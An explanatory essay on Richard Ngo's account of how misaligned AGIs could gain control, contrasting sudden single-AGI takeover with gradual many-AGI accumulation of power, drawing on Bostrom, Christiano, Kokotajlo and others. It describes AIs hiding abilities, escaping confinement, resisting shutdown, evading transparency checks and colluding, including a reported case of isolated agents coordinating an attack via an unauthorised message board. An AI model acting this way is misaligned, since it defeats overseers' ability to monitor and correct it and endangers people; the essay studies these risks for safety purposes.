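# Richard Ngo's Two Routes to AGI Control: Sudden Takeover and Gradual Accumulation of Power

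## What Ngo argues in the "Control" section

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as humans or better. Some researchers worry that people will build AGIs whose goals conflict with what humans want, and that those AGIs will end up with more power than humans. An AGI with the wrong goals might never get the chance to act on them at scale, so anyone who expects a catastrophe also needs to explain how AGIs would gain power. Richard Ngo offered an explanation in "Control", the fifth of six sections in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report of about 15,000 words.

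Ngo had recently left full-time technical safety research for a PhD. He wrote the report because he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments about AGI risk, as the early ones fitted modern machine learning poorly and the later ones were short and scattered. He published it in instalments on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, posting the first few on 28 September 2020 and "Control" on 2 October. Some bibliographies, including Stafforini's online list of works, give the earlier date for "Control" too, probably because the first instalments appeared then.

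### The second species argument

Humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than humans at those same tasks, and do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the second species argument. He defends a version with four premises, and thinks there is a significant chance that all four come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

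1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned with human goals, meaning that they aim at outcomes humans would not want and trade off against what humans do want.
4. Once people have built such AIs, the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future.

The first premise concerns superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The third concerns misalignment, a term Ngo later used slightly differently. In the report, a misaligned AGI is one whose goals conflict with what humans want, which leaves open whether it would try to gain power. Two years later, in Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he said that by "aligned" he roughly meant obedient and by "misaligned" he roughly meant power-seeking,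 which makes trying to gain power part of the definition. Neither definition settles whether a misaligned AGI would succeed in gaining power.

In his conclusion, Ngo says he is most confident in the first of his four premises, then the fourth, the third and the second, judging each on the assumption that the ones before it are true. So he is more confident in the fourth premise, that misaligned superintelligent agents would lead to a loss of human control, than in either of his claims about what goals AGIs will have. He still treats the fourth premise as needing its own argument.

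Ngo argues by analogy. Modern scientific knowledge makes people far more capable than their Stone Age ancestors, yet he very much doubts that one modern human, sent back with nothing but that knowledge, could take over the Stone Age world. A large advantage in knowledge or reasoning does not by itself give an agent control. Whether it does depends on how the world changes from one where humans are the smartest agents to one where AGIs are, which in turn depends on technology, economics and politics. The fourth premise, unlike the first three, is therefore about the world the AGIs arrive in as well as the AGIs themselves.

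### Intelligence brings power, and power is hard to take

Ngo begins with two very general considerations that point in opposite directions. The first is that more intelligence allows an agent to acquire more power, through large-scale coordination and the development of new technology. Both helped the human species take control of the world, and both contributed to later shifts in the distribution of power, such as the industrial revolution. Ngo therefore compares the combined capabilities of humans and aligned AGIs with those of all misaligned AGIs. If humans and aligned AGIs are much less capable of coordinating and developing technology, he expects the misaligned AGIs to develop more new technologies and use them to amass more resources.

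Ngo's expectation does not hold if humans place strong constraints on the misaligned AGIs, or if those AGIs cannot coordinate well with one another. The comparison also counts every aligned AGI on the humans' side, so a world with some misaligned AGIs could remain under human control for as long as the balance between the groups held.

Against this, Ngo observes that taking over the world is very hard, and that people in power usually act when they see their positions eroding. He adds that people reason much better about concrete problems than about distant ones, and that their record of predicting large-scale developments is bad. Solutions that nobody has thought of yet may become obvious once the danger is tangible and the incentive to find them is strong. This possibility casts doubt on the whole argument, and it would do the same to almost any forecast of catastrophe made decades ahead.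 It is a weaker objection if the danger becomes tangible only shortly before it is too late to act.

### Two categories of disaster

Because general considerations of this kind cannot settle much, Ngo turns to scenarios other writers have proposed. He finds that the most compelling ones fall into two categories, which may be called the single-AGI route and the many-AGI route. In the first, which he draws from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one AGI seizes control through new technology. In the second, which he draws from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson, many AGIs gain economic and political power, but no single AGI ever controls the world.

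| | Single-AGI route | Many-AGI route |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | One AGI | Many AGIs, none of which can seize the world alone |
| Means | Technological breakthroughs | Control of companies and institutions, which the AGIs take or humans hand over |
| Relation to the wider economy | Largely separate from it | Inside existing economic and political systems |
| Scenarios Ngo cites | Yudkowsky, Bostrom | Christiano, Hanson |
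| Outcome | Misaligned AIs hold much more power than humans and aligned AIs, and could take humanity's resources for their own goals | The same |

The columns differ on whether a single AGI can gain enough power through breakthroughs to seize control of the world. The speed of AI development mainly determines how plausible this is, but it isn't part of the definition. Hanson fits the second column, though he writes mainly about emulated human minds and worries less about misalignment. Ngo also mentions an outcome worse than either category requires, in which misaligned AGIs are deliberately hostile to human values and, for instance, make threats to force concessions.

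Ngo argues that four factors affect whether humans can stay in control of AGIs that are not fully aligned: the speed of AI development, the transparency of AI systems, constrained deployment, and political and economic coordination among humans. Speed matters mainly because of what he calls the takeoff period, the time AGIs take to go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A shorter takeoff leaves people less time to react. People could try to improve the other three factors.

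### Transparency

A transparent AI system is one whose thoughts and behaviour people can understand and predict. If its overseers could tell that a system was planning something treacherous, they could shut it down before it acted. Ngo notes that the same knowledge would also help in training and make it easier for people to agree on what to do about AGIs. He lists three ways to make AI systems transparent, which he takes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

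One approach is to build interpretability tools, which analyse the inner workings of an existing system. Neuroscience is a discouraging precedent, but Ngo thinks it is difficult partly because researchers struggle to record a living brain at high resolution. In a neural network, they can read every weight (the numbers that training adjusts) and every activation (the values the network computes as it runs), and they can change any of them to see what happens. However, neuroscientists can study one brain architecture for decades, whereas rapid change in the most advanced AI systems could quickly make earlier interpretability work obsolete.

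Developers could also train for transparency by rewarding a system for explaining its thought processes or behaving predictably. Some hypotheses about human evolution imply that people evolved under similar incentives, so Ngo suggests that interaction among many agents could create these incentives for AI systems. However, such interaction might also reward deception.

The remaining approach is to choose designs that are easier to interpret from the start. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, explores many branches of the game tree before it picks a move, and an observer can examine those branches to see what it is planning. This works because AlphaGo has an exact model of Go. A more general agent in a larger environment would have to plan with compressed representations, which are by default much harder to interpret. Ngo also strongly suspects that transparent designs will not perform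 as well as opaque ones. If he is right, a developer who chose transparency would have a less capable system, and competitors would have a reason not to follow.

Humans do have the advantage of access to different versions of an AI over time. If systems slightly less intelligent than humans keep trying to deceive their supervisors, Ngo regards that as pretty clear evidence that more intelligent ones will too. But an unsafe plan can be detected this way only once it affects behaviour. That requires an AI clever enough to think of treachery but not clever enough to see that it would fail, and there may be no such stage. If every AI that realises treachery is an option also realises that it will not work yet, each will behave well until one expects to succeed. Until then, misaligned and aligned systems would look the same from outside, so a clean record would give very little reassurance that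 a system was aligned.

### Constrained deployment

Ngo returns to the Stone Age example and describes the time traveller as an agent "deployed" under severe constraints. The traveller could be in only one place at a time and could not travel or send messages quickly. An accident could easily kill them, and they would have almost no infrastructure to use. An AGI would probably face none of these constraints, because it is software and can run on many different computers.

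The economics of deep learning make the difference larger. Training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so once a developer has trained an AGI, deploying many copies will probably be cheap. A misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack the hardware it needed to make thousands of duplicates of itself that humans could not control. Ngo writes that intuitions about what a "single AGI" can do would then be out of date, and that "second species" would be the better description. We therefore can't distinguish the two routes by counting running programs, since the thousands of duplicates in his example all descend from one system. He raises them as a reason to think that one AGI could do far more than one person.

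In the interview with Filan, Ngo also rejected the idea that a world of many AGIs removes the need to align each one. He said that the first AGI's many copies will be aligned if and only if the first AGI is.

The obvious precaution is to restrict what an AGI can do. Its developers could run it on secure hardware and allow only pre-approved actions, such as answering questions. This seems significantly safer to Ngo, but also less likely in a competitive market. Judging by the trends of 2020, he found it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI personal assistant on their phone. A firm that restricts its system gives up most of what customers would pay for, and makes the world little safer if its rivals do not do the same. Restriction therefore depends on agreement between developers, or on someone with the power to impose it.

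### Coordination among humans

Ngo advises against relying on a high level of coordination. Countries have not coordinated adequately against global warming, even though it is well documented and worsens gradually. The path from present behaviour to future danger is much harder to model for AGI, and without technical solutions there will be strong short-term economic incentives to disregard speculative future events. When Filan asked why anyone would switch on a system they had reason to fear, Ngo answered that people may not really believe the arguments that it is dangerous, since its behaviour would differ in kind from that of any earlier system. Or they may believe the arguments but worry more about an economic or geopolitical rival, in which case they will cut corners to build AGI first.

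A commenter on Ngo's post thought even this was too mild. The commenter predicted that people will enlist AGIs in their conflicts with other people, removing constraints and handing over resources to win, partly because an imperfectly aligned AGI may look like a better ally than the human enemy. That would shift the balance between Ngo's two groups, since some humans would be strengthening the misaligned AGIs on purpose.

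Ngo's second general consideration relied on people in power acting once they see their positions eroding, which protects humanity only if they see it in time. By 2022 he saw no real prospect that people would react to AGI fast enough unless they started preparing in advance. He told Filan that he expected a noticeable ramp-up to AGI but found it hard to say whether it would last more than a couple of years. The world had needed decades to begin taking global warming seriously, and months or years to adjust to the coronavirus.

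How much coordination to expect depends heavily on the other three factors. Ngo thinks consensus will be much easier to build if AI systems approach and pass human-level performance over decades rather than weeks or months, and easier still if weaker systems misbehave in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. But his argument about transparency implies that a sufficiently shrewd AI would withhold the misbehaviour that would persuade governments. Governments, companies and nonprofits also differ in how responsive they are to safety concerns and how able they are to restrict deployment, and agreement becomes harder as the number of leading developers grows.

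### The planning target

These measures don't need to work forever, because Ngo thinks it is more realistic to plan only up to the point when AIs far surpass humans at safety research than to aim straight for a method of aligning arbitrarily intelligent AIs. The goal is then to make sure that those AIs are aligned and that developers use their research to build the next generation. In his summary of the report's newer claims, Ngo extends the target to include governance research, and adds that until that point, people can improve their chances by coordinating to deploy transparent systems in constrained ways.

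This is a much smaller task than solving alignment in general, but Filan raised a difficulty with it. Good safety research seems to require means-end reasoning and a good understanding of people, and an AI with both may already be able to treat people as means. Ngo agreed that this rules out telling a system to go away and solve alignment. He hopes that AIs will overtake humans at useful research before they overtake them at seeking power. Evolution specialised humans much more for expanding into new territory, gathering resources and fighting than for mathematics or reasoning about alignment, and training might give AIs the opposite profile. He called using AGIs for safety research the default proposal he was excited about, but admitted that he could not name a specific version he thought would work.

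The takeovers that matter to this plan are those that happen before people can hand safety research over to aligned AIs. Ngo holds that which of the two categories of disaster is more likely to happen before then depends on the four factors and on the intelligence, agency and goals of the AIs that people build.

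## A single AGI seizes control through new technology

In the single-AGI route, one AGI gets far enough ahead of everyone else in research to develop technology that nobody else has, then uses it to take control of the world. It may earn money or hire people along the way, but it does not need to become a large part of the economy first. Yudkowsky set out much of the reasoning behind this idea in 2006, and the best-known version is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

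### How one AGI could get ahead

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argues that people underestimate what an intelligent machine could do because the word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein or a clever professor with no money. He thinks they should compare humans with other animals instead. Guns exist only because humans invented them, so he rejects the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun. Early humans had no impressive teeth or claws, and nothing about them suggested that their descendants would drive tanks. In Yudkowsky's words, "We invented the battleground on which we defeated lions and wolves." An AGI with no army and no money might likewise win by means its opponents had never considered.

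Bostrom is more specific about the abilities an AGI would need, listing six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, an AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation at that task. But it doesn't need to start with all six, because an AI good enough at AI research could use that skill to acquire the others.

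Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers build a "seed AI", which can improve itself but at first relies on its programmers for most of the work. Once it becomes better than they are at designing AI, each improvement helps it make the next, and it becomes superintelligent. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and pretending to cooperate while it escapes any confinement and acquires money and computing power. When it no longer needs secrecy, it pursues its goals openly, perhaps after eliminating anyone who could oppose it.

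Because the AI starts out as software, it also needs some way to act on the physical world. Bostrom thinks one human accomplice would probably be enough. He retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI makes a breakthrough in molecular biology, gets people to do the first laboratory work, and progresses from crude molecular machines to advanced nanotechnology. The science is far beyond human ability, but people can already persuade others to follow simple instructions.

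Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human could write down. This makes the general claim hard to refute, because an objection to one step of one story doesn't disprove it. The claim is also hard to support, because anyone who believes an unspecified plan would work needs some other reason to think such a plan exists.

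### Decisive strategic advantage

In Bostrom's terms, the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other respects large enough to take complete control of the world. Whether an actor has one depends on its rivals as well as its own technology. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology which would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks. An AI could destroy civilisation and itself without ever having a decisive strategic advantage.

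A leading project is more likely to get such an advantage if its rivals cannot copy it quickly. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country trailed the first by about one month for human spaceflight, 49 months for the atomic bomb and 60 months for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. Espionage and public information often helped the country that was behind. Bostrom suggests that an AI might be better at keeping secrets than a human organisation, because its parts need not have interests of their own and a competitor could not poach or bribe them. It might also be able to sabotage competing projects.

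The most natural historical test of the idea is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage then. It did not use the bomb to take over the world, although some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom explains that human organisations often avoid such gambles because they dislike risk, follow moral rules or cannot predict what would follow. An AI might have none of these reasons.

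It is also doubtful that an attack would have worked. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject. One participant suggested that the United States could have used its few bombs to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that any small group involved would have found it hard to take over by the same means. A state with enormous resources and a revolutionary weapon that no one else had may therefore still have lacked a decisive strategic advantage.

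### The premise that the route depends on

Ngo notes that earlier scenarios have featured superhuman nanotechnology, biotechnology or hacking, and accepts that nobody can describe these technologies in much detail because they do not exist yet. He still thinks it very likely that some future technology would give a decisive strategic advantage to an actor that alone possessed it. This is a fairly modest claim. A modern army could have overrun any medieval kingdom, and it would be surprising if later technology offered no comparable advantage over today's armies.

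The single-AGI route depends on the stronger premise that one AGI can gain enough power through breakthroughs to seize control of the world. The AGI has to discover a suitable technology well before anyone else and build it with whatever resources it can get. It also has to do so before others stop it or catch up, which is why Ngo gives the speed of AI development so much weight. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), most discussion of AI, at least until recently, has assumed that a single AGI will end up in control of everything, and many scenarios leave this assumption unstated.

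In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that greater intelligence may not bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis answered that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He asked what would happen if a superintelligence compared to humans as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a human does to a mouse. Some participants in the reading group suspected that humans owe their power mostly to culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. If they are right, an AGI would benefit less from raw intelligence than Bostrom supposes, though it could still read everything that people have written.

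Building things also takes time, even for a very intelligent designer. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. An AGI could probably avoid some of the delays in human projects, but it would still have to run experiments, obtain materials and construct equipment, much of it without attracting attention. This objection is strongest against nanotechnology and biotechnology and much weaker against hacking, which requires little more than computers, though controlling computers would not by itself give an AGI control of the world.

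The size of the world economy is another obstacle. Participants in Grace's reading group discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Christiano said that even then the team would produce only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant replied that an AI would not need to outproduce the world if it could control the right part of it, such as most of the armies in the northern hemisphere, or steal what others produced. Christiano thought it significantly more likely that others would seize the AI's assets by force. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but without such changes he saw little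 reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### How hard is it to take over the world?

Readers who commented on a draft of Ngo's report disagreed about how hard takeover would be. Ngo later published most of the substantive threads in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. In one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, challenged the view that takeover is very hard by citing three early sixteenth-century conquerors: Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque.

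Kokotajlo had described the campaigns of the three men in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later, he launched a final assault on the capital of an empire of several million people. Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

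Better technology helped all three conquistadors, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they or their countrymen had done this sort of thing before. He concludes that an AI only somewhat more capable than its opponents might be able to take over, perhaps without any new physical technology.

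Some readers thought disease was the main cause of the conquistadors' success and that Kokotajlo had left it out. European diseases killed a huge share of the native population of the Americas, and smallpox had already killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. One commenter pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, even though many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas, and argued that this was because Africans had immunity. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long history books, and wrote in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed. Albuquerque's success is Kokotajlo's best evidence because it is the one case in which disease played no part, but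 Albuquerque only wanted to hold ports and did not conquer an empire.

The conquistadors also had a great deal of help. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Kokotajlo replied in the reading group that an AGI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AGI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

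This is a reasonable answer, and the three cases show that a small group can sometimes gain power over a much larger population by exploiting its divisions. But they give less support to the single-AGI route as Ngo describes it, because the conquistadors relied on technology their own societies already had and won largely through alliances, hostages and broken promises. An AGI that followed their example would be working within human politics, which is closer to how AGIs gain power in the many-AGI route. None of the three came close to conquering the world, either, and Spain took about forty years to complete its control of Peru.

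One commenter on the draft doubted that a single person could have conquered the world in any era, and Ngo's example of the time traveller in the Stone Age supports this doubt. But an individual human may be the wrong comparison, because even the smallest of these expeditions had well over a hundred men, and an AGI could run many copies of itself.

Kokotajlo proposed using Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and often betray alliances as they compete for control of Europe, to test whether a modest advantage in strategy and persuasion can be enough to take over. If unusually skilled players won very often, that would suggest it can. Ngo replied that win rates mostly reflect the rules of the game. Unlike the real world, Diplomacy is designed to let one player conquer the board, so we learn little from the fact that somebody wins. He later partly retracted his scepticism, saying that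 such tests could help show how much difference skill makes when the rules stay the same, but not how hard it is to take over the real world.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, argued that an AI running far faster than humans may not need human politics. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. It would have little reason to build coalitions if it could finish its plans before its opponents had held a meeting. Tallinn's argument supports the single-AGI route more directly than the example of the conquistadors does, because it explains why an AGI might act separately from human institutions. But the AGI would still have to wait for experiments and factories, unless it could take over using existing equipment.

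### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer's control. Sable acquires money and computing power, gets humans to work for it, and releases an engineered disease that leaves people more dependent on AI. It eventually develops technology far beyond humanity's, and humans die out. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that events will follow this course. They compare the situation to a chess game against a much stronger program, in which a spectator can be confident that the program will win without being able to predict the moves.

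The chess comparison supports the claim that humans would lose to a superintelligence that opposed them, but it does not show that one AI would be so far ahead of all others that it faced no serious opponent. Sable also relies on human workers, money and institutions for much of the story, so its rise depends more on the wider economy than Ngo's description of the route suggests.

Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in her review *More Was Possible* (2025). She argued that the book's case depends on AI becoming superintelligent too suddenly for people to learn from weaker systems first, and that its authors do too little to defend this assumption. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the book's central argument does not require a sudden jump. In his view, a superintelligence with the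 wrong goals would be deadly even if AI had improved gradually. Even if Harms is right, the single-AGI route still needs an explanation of why one system would be far enough ahead to win alone.

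## Many AGIs gain economic and political power

In the many-AGI route, AGIs gain control of companies and institutions, and people come to depend on them so heavily that the AGIs eventually have no reason to obey human laws. No single system needs to be far ahead of the rest. Ngo takes this scenario mainly from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Part I describes a society that gradually loses its ability to steer itself, and Part II describes AI systems that seek power and wait to take it until they can keep it.

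### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano introduces Part I with the example of someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice, and who can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help was any good. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so Christiano expects it to help people much more with goals they can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, than with goals they cannot, such as actually preventing crime.

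Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure, and Christiano thinks AI would strengthen this tendency. Companies would still pursue profit, but they would increasingly make it by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would create a false sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. People would notice some of these problems and respond with better measures or new rules. As the systems became more complex, however, humans would no longer understand them well enough to do this and would need AI to make the corrections, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable.

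In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and the loss of control would look much like today's corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others economically and militarily.

The resemblance to ordinary politics is also a reason for doubt. Tobias Baumann, who commented on Christiano's post, pointed out that human organisations already pursue what is easy to measure and try to expand their influence, and that people can usually keep them in check to some degree. AI might make these problems better or worse. Christiano answered that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which mostly means trying things and doing more of what works. He did not think every advanced AI must have this weakness.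 Another commenter, Rohin Shah, expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning as well. If they can do that quickly enough, the argument in Part I is much weaker.

### Systems that seek influence

Part II adds AI systems that try to keep and expand their own influence, behavior Christiano calls influence-seeking. Developers could create such systems unintentionally, because training searches through a very large number of possible systems and keeps those that perform well. A system that wanted influence and understood its situation would also perform well, so that people would rely on it. Its training results could look just like those of a system that only wanted to do its job.

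Christiano does not know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas few match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one with roughly the intended goals before any system is sophisticated enough to seek influence well. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that developers would get them almost every time even if they tried hard not to.

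At first, these systems would make themselves useful and seem harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might take the money and disappear, or an automated police system might defend itself when people tried to shut it down. People would understand the danger in general terms but not know how large it was. If they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more.

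Eventually, society would depend on automated systems so much that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many of them stop behaving as intended at about the same time. From then on, influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from holding power after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. He thinks the catastrophe would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail and make the shock worse, which would push others into conditions unlike those in their training and cause them to fail too. The survivors would be left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they could not get rid of. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", although he adds that it could happen without any obvious destruction. For example, military leaders might give an order, find that their automated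 forces ignored it, and run into the same problem each time they tried to respond.

Ngo is quoting Part II when he writes of a point where we "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". His many-AGI route can therefore build up gradually and still end abruptly. Kokotajlo pointed out that Christiano's story closely matches Bostrom's, in which an AI prepares in secret, turns on humans and takes over. In Christiano's version, many systems across the economy do the preparing, and people give them much of the power they need.

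Ngo also found Part II vague. He returned to the essay hoping to quote its examples of influence-seeking systems, but could not tell what the failing systems would be doing. He also could not tell whether they would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one at a time. He said he was lowering his credence in the scenario. Part II gives a reason why AIs might turn on humans, but much less detail about what they would need to succeed.

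### Military force

Christiano's talk of "influence" can make the many-AGI route sound less violent than it is. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, complained that Christiano's essay misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize control. He cited a Vox article that described Part I of the essay as human irrelevance rather than extinction. Shulman expected that any effective army would by then be robotic, so AIs in conflict with humans would have military force that humans could not overcome.

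Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important aspect of Part II. He counted control of the military as a central example of influence, and admitted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he expected humans to lose before AIs were strong enough to defeat a united humanity, because AIs would have easier ways to win than a clean war. He worried that emphasising armies would make human unity look like a solution when it would only give humans more time.

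He did not think robot armies were a short-term concern in Part I, where he expected developers to succeed in building systems that avoided killing people. Even there, he thought robots would take over soon after humans lost the ability to steer society, perhaps about a year later. Shulman doubted that the intermediate stage would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align later systems better and undo the damage, but that if they had lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly everything. On either view, the many-AGI route can end with AIs controlling military force, as the single-AGI route can.

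### Corporations and emulated minds

Ngo compares the many-AGI route to the present, in which large corporations and institutions can amass power even when most people disapprove of their goals. But he argues that these organisations are under pressure to respect human values because humans staff them, and that groups of AGIs would not be under this pressure. A company that wants to do something monstrous needs employees who will do it, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A company run by AGIs would not face this obstacle unless the AGIs objected.

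Human staff are not a very reliable safeguard, since ordinary employees and soldiers have carried out many atrocities. Laws also restrain organisations. Ngo wrote in 2021 that governments can fairly easily punish even the biggest companies if politicians and the public turn against them. The same laws could apply to companies run by AGIs, but they work only if courts, police and armies enforce them. In Part II, AIs gain influence inside those institutions too.

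In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described another way humans could lose their economic position. An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Because copying a good worker is cheap, Hanson expects ems to take over almost all jobs, leaving humans to live on investments and other assets. Ngo takes from Hanson the idea that virtual minds could come to control the economy because biological humans cannot compete at strategically important tasks.

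Ngo was sceptical about the details of Hanson's scenario but thought it raised a crucial point. Even minds that began as copies of people could end up with very different values, because ems are easy to edit and copy, and pressure for economic efficiency might gradually remove traits that we value. The scenario supports Ngo's claim that humans could lose their position to better competitors, but gives less support to the claim that the competitors would turn on them.

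### Ngo and Christiano's exchange in 2021

In January 2021, Ngo published a post about risks from narrow, non-agentic AI systems, which lack general capabilities and do not act as autonomous agents. He treated Part I as one of these risks and was highly sceptical of it. An AI that hid police failures from surveys and researchers would have to plan over long periods and overcome creative human opposition. Ngo thought such a system would be a misaligned AGI rather than a narrow tool, and that one that general would be easier to train on vague goals. He also doubted that competition would force institutions to hand over so much power, since the biggest tech companies have huge cash reserves and governments heavily regulate sectors such as finance and healthcare.

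Christiano replied that he had said nothing about narrowness or agency. The AIs in Part I, like those in Part II, understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. It is the developers who work by trial and error, because they do not understand the systems and must pick whichever get good results. Ngo said he was much more sympathetic to the argument on this reading. He added a note to his post saying he no longer fully endorsed his section on Christiano, and removed the section from the EA Forum copy.

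They still disagreed about what AIs would learn to want. An AI rewarded for carrying out instructions might come to want to follow them, or to want high ratings from the people who give them. These motives lead to the same behaviour until the AI can fool its evaluators. Ngo thought obedience was the more natural result, because an AI responds to instructions throughout its training and for most of that time is not very good at fooling humans. He also expected people to study deployed AIs far more thoroughly than they could during training, perhaps with whole academic disciplines devoted to the work. Christiano replied that both kinds of AI would look good over long periods, so developers could not tell which they had. He was not especially pessimistic. He would argue to people who thought good motives very unlikely that the chance was at least 25% or 50% if developers really tried, and to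 optimists that it was at most 50% or 75%.

The discussion also turned to why people could not keep working on alignment and replace bad systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they might keep trying and failing, because the problem was too hard or the research was poor. He thought that even if a billion dollars a year were being spent on alignment at the time of the exchange, most of it could plausibly go to irrelevant work. There might also be little time. He found it quite plausible that massive investment would not come until five to ten years before a singularity, the point at which AI would make technological change extremely fast. People might then try to replace the deployed systems and fail, or everything might look fine to them because they could no longer perceive or affect most of what was happening.

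Part I might therefore also end abruptly, unless people were too disorganised to fight back, which Christiano thought might be the most likely way to fail. He later clarified that AIs seeking power is the main way the problems in Part I become permanent. The two parts of his essay are therefore more connected than they first appear, because bad measurements can do great harm, and that harm is much harder to reverse if the AIs resist replacement.

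### Whether AGIs would act together

Many AIs would have to stop cooperating with humans at about the same time to cause the disaster in Part II. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, raised the question of collusion among AGIs in his comments on Ngo's argument. Ngo had put a similar objection to Christiano in 2019, arguing that the AIs with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have an incentive to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could do the world permanent damage if they all launched coups simultaneously, but who are unlikely to do so unless they can coordinate and make a binding agreement that would outlast the coups.

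Wei Dai, who often writes about AI risk, replied that such a failure does not require particularly strong coordination. For example, many military commanders seized power for themselves during China's Warlord Era in the early twentieth century. Wei Dai thought that today's leaders, especially in rich democracies, don't do the same because they see nothing to gain from it. AIs might see more to gain, because they could expect humans to eventually regain the influence they had lost, or expect to seize a lot of human property in the confusion.

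Ngo thought the difficulty of coordinating depended on how powerful each AI was. Getting enough of them to coordinate while other systems opposed them would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Another commenter noted that each AI would be tempted to act before its rivals did, making humans more likely to notice and respond. But AGIs may be better at coordinating than people are, especially if many of them are copies of one system. Wei Dai suggested that AIs with different goals might merge those goals into one.

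The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Agents used the board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This single incident is weak evidence that the AGIs in Ngo's route would coordinate, because the agents all came from one developer, whereas those AGIs could have different makers, conflicting goals and much to lose.

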